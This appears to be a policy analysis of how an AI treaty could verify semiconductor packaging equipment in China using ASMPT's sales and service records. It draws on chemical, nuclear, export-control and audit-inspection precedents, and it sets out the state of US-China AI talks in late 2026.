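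The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of that rule, also warns of consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, so Singapore might have its own reasons to collect better records. But if Singapore shared ASMPT's treaty reports with American licensing officials, Beijing could more easily present the whole system as an extension of American export controls.

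Obeying the American rules is risky in China too. Morgan Lewis says the "highest-risk activity" under the new Chinese laws is ending business with a Chinese company to comply with foreign sanctions or export controls. ASMPT would probably risk more retaliation by dropping a Chinese customer because of a licence refusal than by filing a treaty report on the machines that customer already owns.

### Whether Beijing would hold back

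China needs foreign bonders for the high-bandwidth memory and large processor packages it is trying to make, so Beijing may be reluctant to drive ASMPT out. Much of the Chinese equipment that might replace these machines was still in early testing in September 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a digest of a Korean news report. The digest also predicts that Chinese chipmakers will prefer domestic tools even if they perform slightly worse, so Beijing may become less reluctant as those tools improve.

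Beijing has limited its retaliation when the damage spread too widely. It eased its restrictions on Nexperia's exports within weeks and suspended some of its measures against American firms during trade talks. While those measures were in force, Chinese companies could apply for permission to deal with the listed firms. A packaging plant with a broken bonder could probably apply too.

However, Beijing can block the reports without losing the machines. It can forbid the mainland units to send records, which won't hurt Chinese factories as long as ASMPT keeps repairing their bonders. If Beijing also wants to hurt the company, it can steer orders for ordinary machines to other suppliers. So China's need for bonders protects ASMPT's business there much better than it protects the flow of information to Singapore.

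That protection would also shrink if the treaty's members banned bonder sales to China, because Beijing would then risk losing only repairs and parts for the machines already there. The service records would matter more to inspectors, but Beijing would have less reason to tolerate ASMPT sharing them.

Treaty members could give Beijing less reason to single out ASMPT by placing the same reporting duty on every maker of bonders. If Hanmi and Kulicke & Soffa also had to report, Beijing could not gain secrecy by sending ASMPT's customers to them. This would require South Korea to join, and probably the United States.

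The members could also promise to cover part of ASMPT's losses. Replacing the gross profit on half of its Chinese sales would cost about US$200 million a year at 2026 rates. ASMPT's directors would then find it easier to file an honest report, though the money would not help a manager in Shenzhen who had received a prohibition order.

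## Reporting through Chinese authorities if China joins the treaty

If China joined the treaty, Beijing could order ASMPT's mainland units to file reports it would otherwise forbid. An engineer in Suzhou, for example, could be legally required to send a service report abroad, which might now be illegal. But reports on Chinese plants would pass through the Chinese government, whose compliance they are supposed to check, and officials could remove entries before forwarding them.

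### How consent would change the law

Mainland officials and courts mostly work from domestic rules, so to protect ASMPT's staff, Beijing would have to sign the treaty and also do roughly the following.

1. Pass an implementing law that requires anyone on the mainland who owns, sells, installs or services a bonder to report it, with penalties for leaving one out.
2. Choose a national authority to collect the reports, send them to the treaty office and receive inspectors.
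3. Approve the transfers in advance, so that a report in the agreed format does not need a separate decision each time.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under the treaties that China has joined, so an AI treaty would give them a legal basis for approving such requests. Advance approval matters because the cyberspace authority has 45 working days for a security assessment and can take longer in complicated cases. If each batch of service reports needed its own assessment, the reports would always be out of date by the time the treaty office received them.

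China's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention has its office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also promotes the country's chip industry. If the ministry handled reports on bonders too, it would know the plants well but have a strong reason to protect them.

Chinese membership would also reduce the risk of retaliation. The treaty could forbid members from punishing a company for an honest report, and Beijing would then violate the treaty if it blacklisted ASMPT for filing one.

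### Where entries could disappear

Beijing could use the implementing law to exempt plants that do defence work, and other governments would at least see that exemption. Officials could also secretly delete entries from reports before filing them.

Every member, including the United States, would have this power over its own filing. Arms treaties usually allow this and try to limit the damage through inspections and outside records. China has already accepted several such arrangements, which vary widely in how much foreigners can see.

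| Arrangement | What China discloses | Who sees it | How long access takes or took | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Former weapons sites, chemical plants above set sizes, trade in listed chemicals | The treaty organisation in The Hague, and other members under confidentiality rules | First declaration due in 30 days; two to five days' notice for most industrial inspections | Possibly some weapons-related sites, according to American officials |
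| Additional Protocol (2002) | Nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | More than three years from signature to entry into force | Weapons work and most purely domestic activity |
| End-use visits (2004) | Whether licensed American goods are where the buyer said they would be | American export-control officers, accompanied by Chinese officials | Varies, with long delays before late 2022 | Goods that did not need a licence |
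| Audit inspections (2022) | Audit papers and interviews with auditors | American audit inspectors | More than a decade of obstruction, then a few weeks | Nothing that the inspectors asked for, by their own account |

### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China declared former weapons production sites, and international inspectors have confirmed that it destroyed or converted them. China has since received several hundred inspections, many of them at ordinary chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons chooses which plants to visit, but its routine visits are only to sites China has declared, so they are a good way to check those sites but a poor way to find undeclared ones.

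Under the convention, a member can demand that inspectors visit an undeclared site in another member country, which is called a challenge inspection. No member seems to have ever requested one. American officials said in 2003 that China might not have declared all its weapons-related facilities, and the State Department has declined in more recent reports to certify that China is complying, because of its research on toxins and drug-based agents. The United States has still not demanded a challenge inspection there. Governments probably hesitate because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser. A service record showing a particular bonder at an undeclared address would make such a demand much easier to justify.

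The convention also has the exporting and importing states each declare how much of certain chemicals moved between them in a year, and the organisation compares the figures. These often differ for innocent reasons. One country may count a shipment in December and the other in January, or they may have different rules for mixtures. In 2008 the members adopted common guidelines for counting. Bonders should be easier to count because each has a serial number, though a treaty would still need a rule for machines at sea on 31 December.

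### Nuclear exports

The IAEA's model Additional Protocol comes closest to a reporting duty on toolmakers. It requires an exporting state to tell the agency about each sale of listed nuclear equipment, including the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer will use it. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm. If bonders were on such a list, Singapore would report ASMPT's sales and China would confirm its purchases.

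In 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, reportedly from China, without declaring it. If China had reported the sale at the time, the agency could have checked it against Iran's accounts about twelve years before Iran acknowledged the import.

China's protocol is much narrower than the model protocol. It covers dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, so it helps the agency look for hidden programmes in those states but reveals little about China's. It is therefore decent evidence that Beijing will report what Chinese firms sell to others. An AI treaty would need ASMPT's reports on what Chinese firms buy, and the protocol is hardly any evidence that Beijing would accept those.

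China has also stopped declaring its stock of civilian plutonium, which it used to do voluntarily every year. Its last figures were for 2016, and it stopped while it was building plants that would separate more plutonium. An AI treaty should make reports compulsory and set a date after which a missing report counts as a breach.

### American end-use visits

American officials sometimes visit a foreign buyer to check that it has the goods named in an export licence and uses them as promised. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges these visits in China and sends its own staff along. Checking a bonder this way would be simple and valuable, because the officer could read the serial number on the machine.

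The weakness is that the ministry decides when checks happen, and American officials complained for years about delays. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced a deadline. If a foreign government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days, the department could put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to get. After another 60 days it could begin moving the buyer to the much stricter Entity List. The department added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List the same day. By mid-December visits had resumed, and the department had removed about 25 Chinese names from the list.

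This was probably due largely to the deadline, although China was also relaxing its pandemic restrictions at about that time. American officers still saw only what the licences covered, so a buyer could show them a licensed machine in one building and keep unlicensed ones in the next.

### Audit papers in Hong Kong

Company audits provide the best evidence that Beijing can allow thorough access. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Chinese authorities had obstructed its inspections in the mainland and Hong Kong for more than a decade, according to the PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022). In December 2021 the PCAOB reported that these authorities insisted on a cooperative agreement before giving access, but kept taking positions that prevented such agreements from being completed or fully carried out. A treaty office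 could face the same tactic if it let Beijing settle the details of reporting after China joined.

Congress put pressure on China with a 2020 law that threatened to ban trading in a company's shares after three years of blocked inspections, and it later cut this to two. On 26 August 2022 China agreed that the PCAOB alone would choose what to inspect, and that its inspectors could see complete papers, keep what they needed, and question anyone who had worked on an audit. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) notes that the mainland securities regulator stressed that the deal was reciprocal and said the two sides would coordinate in advance. The two governments may have been describing different parts of the process, since inspectors who make every choice still need someone to book rooms and call witnesses.

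The inspectors began within weeks, and more than 30 worked in Hong Kong over nine weeks that autumn. They examined two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They chose five audits at the start and added three later, one after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They deliberately included the kinds of client Beijing had treated as sensitive, such as large state-owned enterprises. The PCAOB (2022) reported that Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing, met both deadlines for transferring documents and produced the witnesses on time.

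The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which suggests that nobody had carefully cleaned up the papers beforehand. But officials had less reason to interfere with these papers, because a careless audit embarrasses an accounting firm but does not threaten Chinese security in the way that revealing a secret AI plant's address might.

The access has also lasted. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm for failures, including in its audit of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain with a history of accounting fraud. That December it had new inspection reports on BDO Limited in Hong Kong and Da Hua on the mainland. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January* (2026) describes sanctions on another Hong Kong firm under the board's new leadership.

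However, officials or companies can filter information before an inspector asks for it. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their future audits. Since March 2023, Chinese companies listing abroad have also needed approval before giving their auditors documents that contain state secrets. An inspector may therefore see every page in an auditor's file without learning what the client withheld. ASMPT's service files would have the same weakness if a customer told ASMPT's engineer to leave something out.

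The audit deal's use of Hong Kong would still be worth copying. Mainland staff bring complete files there, and inspectors read them and decide which pages to keep. Hong Kong's own audit regulator has a slower version of this. It agreed in 2019 to get mainland papers through China's finance ministry and received its first batch in December 2020, according to RPC's *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection*.

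The other is an automatic penalty. Treaty members could agree to suspend new bonder sales to any member whose filings were more than 60 days late. China could not easily call a suspension discriminatory, because it would have accepted the rule in advance and the rule would also apply to the United States.

### Two filings or one

Two governments could separately send ASMPT's information to the treaty office. Singapore would file the company's sales from head-office records, and China would file the purchases that factories in China declare. Beijing might instead insist that its national authority file both, arguing that information about mainland factories is China's to release.

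Suppose ASMPT ships 40 bonders to China in a year, with serial numbers 1 to 40. Number 27 goes to a hidden plant, and Chinese officials want to keep it secret.

| Who files | Machines in the sales filing | Machines in the purchase filing | What the treaty office notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore files sales from factory records; China files purchases | 40 | 39 | Nobody in China has declared number 27 |
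| China's authority files both and removes number 27 | 39 | 39 | Nothing |
| Singapore and China both file figures supplied by ASMPT's mainland units, which have left out number 27 | 39 | 39 | Nothing |

The treaty office should compare serial numbers as well as totals. Chinese officials could bring their total back up to 40 by declaring a second-hand bonder from Malaysia, and the totals would match even though number 27 was still missing. Malaysia would also have to report used bonders leaving the country, because ASMPT may not know about the resale.

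The last case in the table could happen without anyone in Singapore acting dishonestly. Singapore's officials ask ASMPT for its worldwide sales, the head office asks each region for its figures, and Shenzhen sends a list of 39 machines. China and Singapore then file the same edited list, and the treaty office takes their agreement as confirmation. To prevent this, Singapore should base its filing on the factory's list of finished machines and on dispatch papers, and check that every serial number has a destination. If ASMPT built number 27 but has no record of where it went, Singapore could ask about it before filing.

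The mainland units could still supply the installation and service reports for China's filing. Singapore's list would provide a check on those reports, so the mainland units should not also be the source for that list.

If Chinese officials cheated carefully, the split system would rarely produce a mismatch. They can copy the mainland units' files, and their own customs service records imports, so they would know roughly what Singapore would report. They would probably declare all 40 machines and give a false address for number 27. The split system would still help the treaty office, because officials who cannot hide a machine's existence have to name a place where inspectors can look for it.

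How well a visit works depends on who chooses the machines. Suppose China has declared 90 bonders, and five of them are really at a hidden plant. If the treaty office picks 20 of the 90 at random and demands to see them, the chance that it picks none of the five is

(70 × 69 × 68 × 67 × 66) ÷ (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ≈ 0.28.

Inspectors therefore have about a 72% chance of finding that at least one machine is missing. Checking 40 machines raises this to about 95%. If China's authority picks the machines, the chance is close to zero however many the inspectors see. The treaty would need to let inspectors choose the machines, as the PCAOB can choose which audits it inspects, and visit at short notice, since an owner with several days' warning might move a bonder back in time.

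China would have reasons to accept the split system. Singapore can file its own companies' invoices without Chinese permission, so China would gain little by refusing. Singapore's records could also help China answer a false accusation. If an American intelligence agency claimed that a factory had 60 ASMPT bonders and Singapore's records accounted for only 40, the claim would look doubtful. China would also get the same information about bonders in the United States.

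### Where the US-China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but they are far from a treaty that would need ASMPT's records. Their trade negotiators discussed AI in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

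On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the countries would use the channel to warn each other of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, the public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

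Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. No public account seems to describe a separate session of the new dialogue. The exchange due by November may have been the leaders' own conversation and their aides' preparations, or it may be late.

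Bessent described the most specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written version would be of little use to anyone counting bonders, because it limits how armies use AI, not hardware.

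None of these accounts mentions inspections, declarations of AI hardware or reports from equipment makers. They mention chips only as something the United States refuses to sell. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new chip rule, which the US Commerce Department had issued three days before the summit. Negotiators would have to move the discussion from who may buy chips to counting the chips in both countries.

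Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which makes an early treaty unlikely. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce. If the incident channel gets permanent staff in both capitals, each government would have an office that the other could ask about a missing machine. Neither government has publicly proposed using the channel for such questions.
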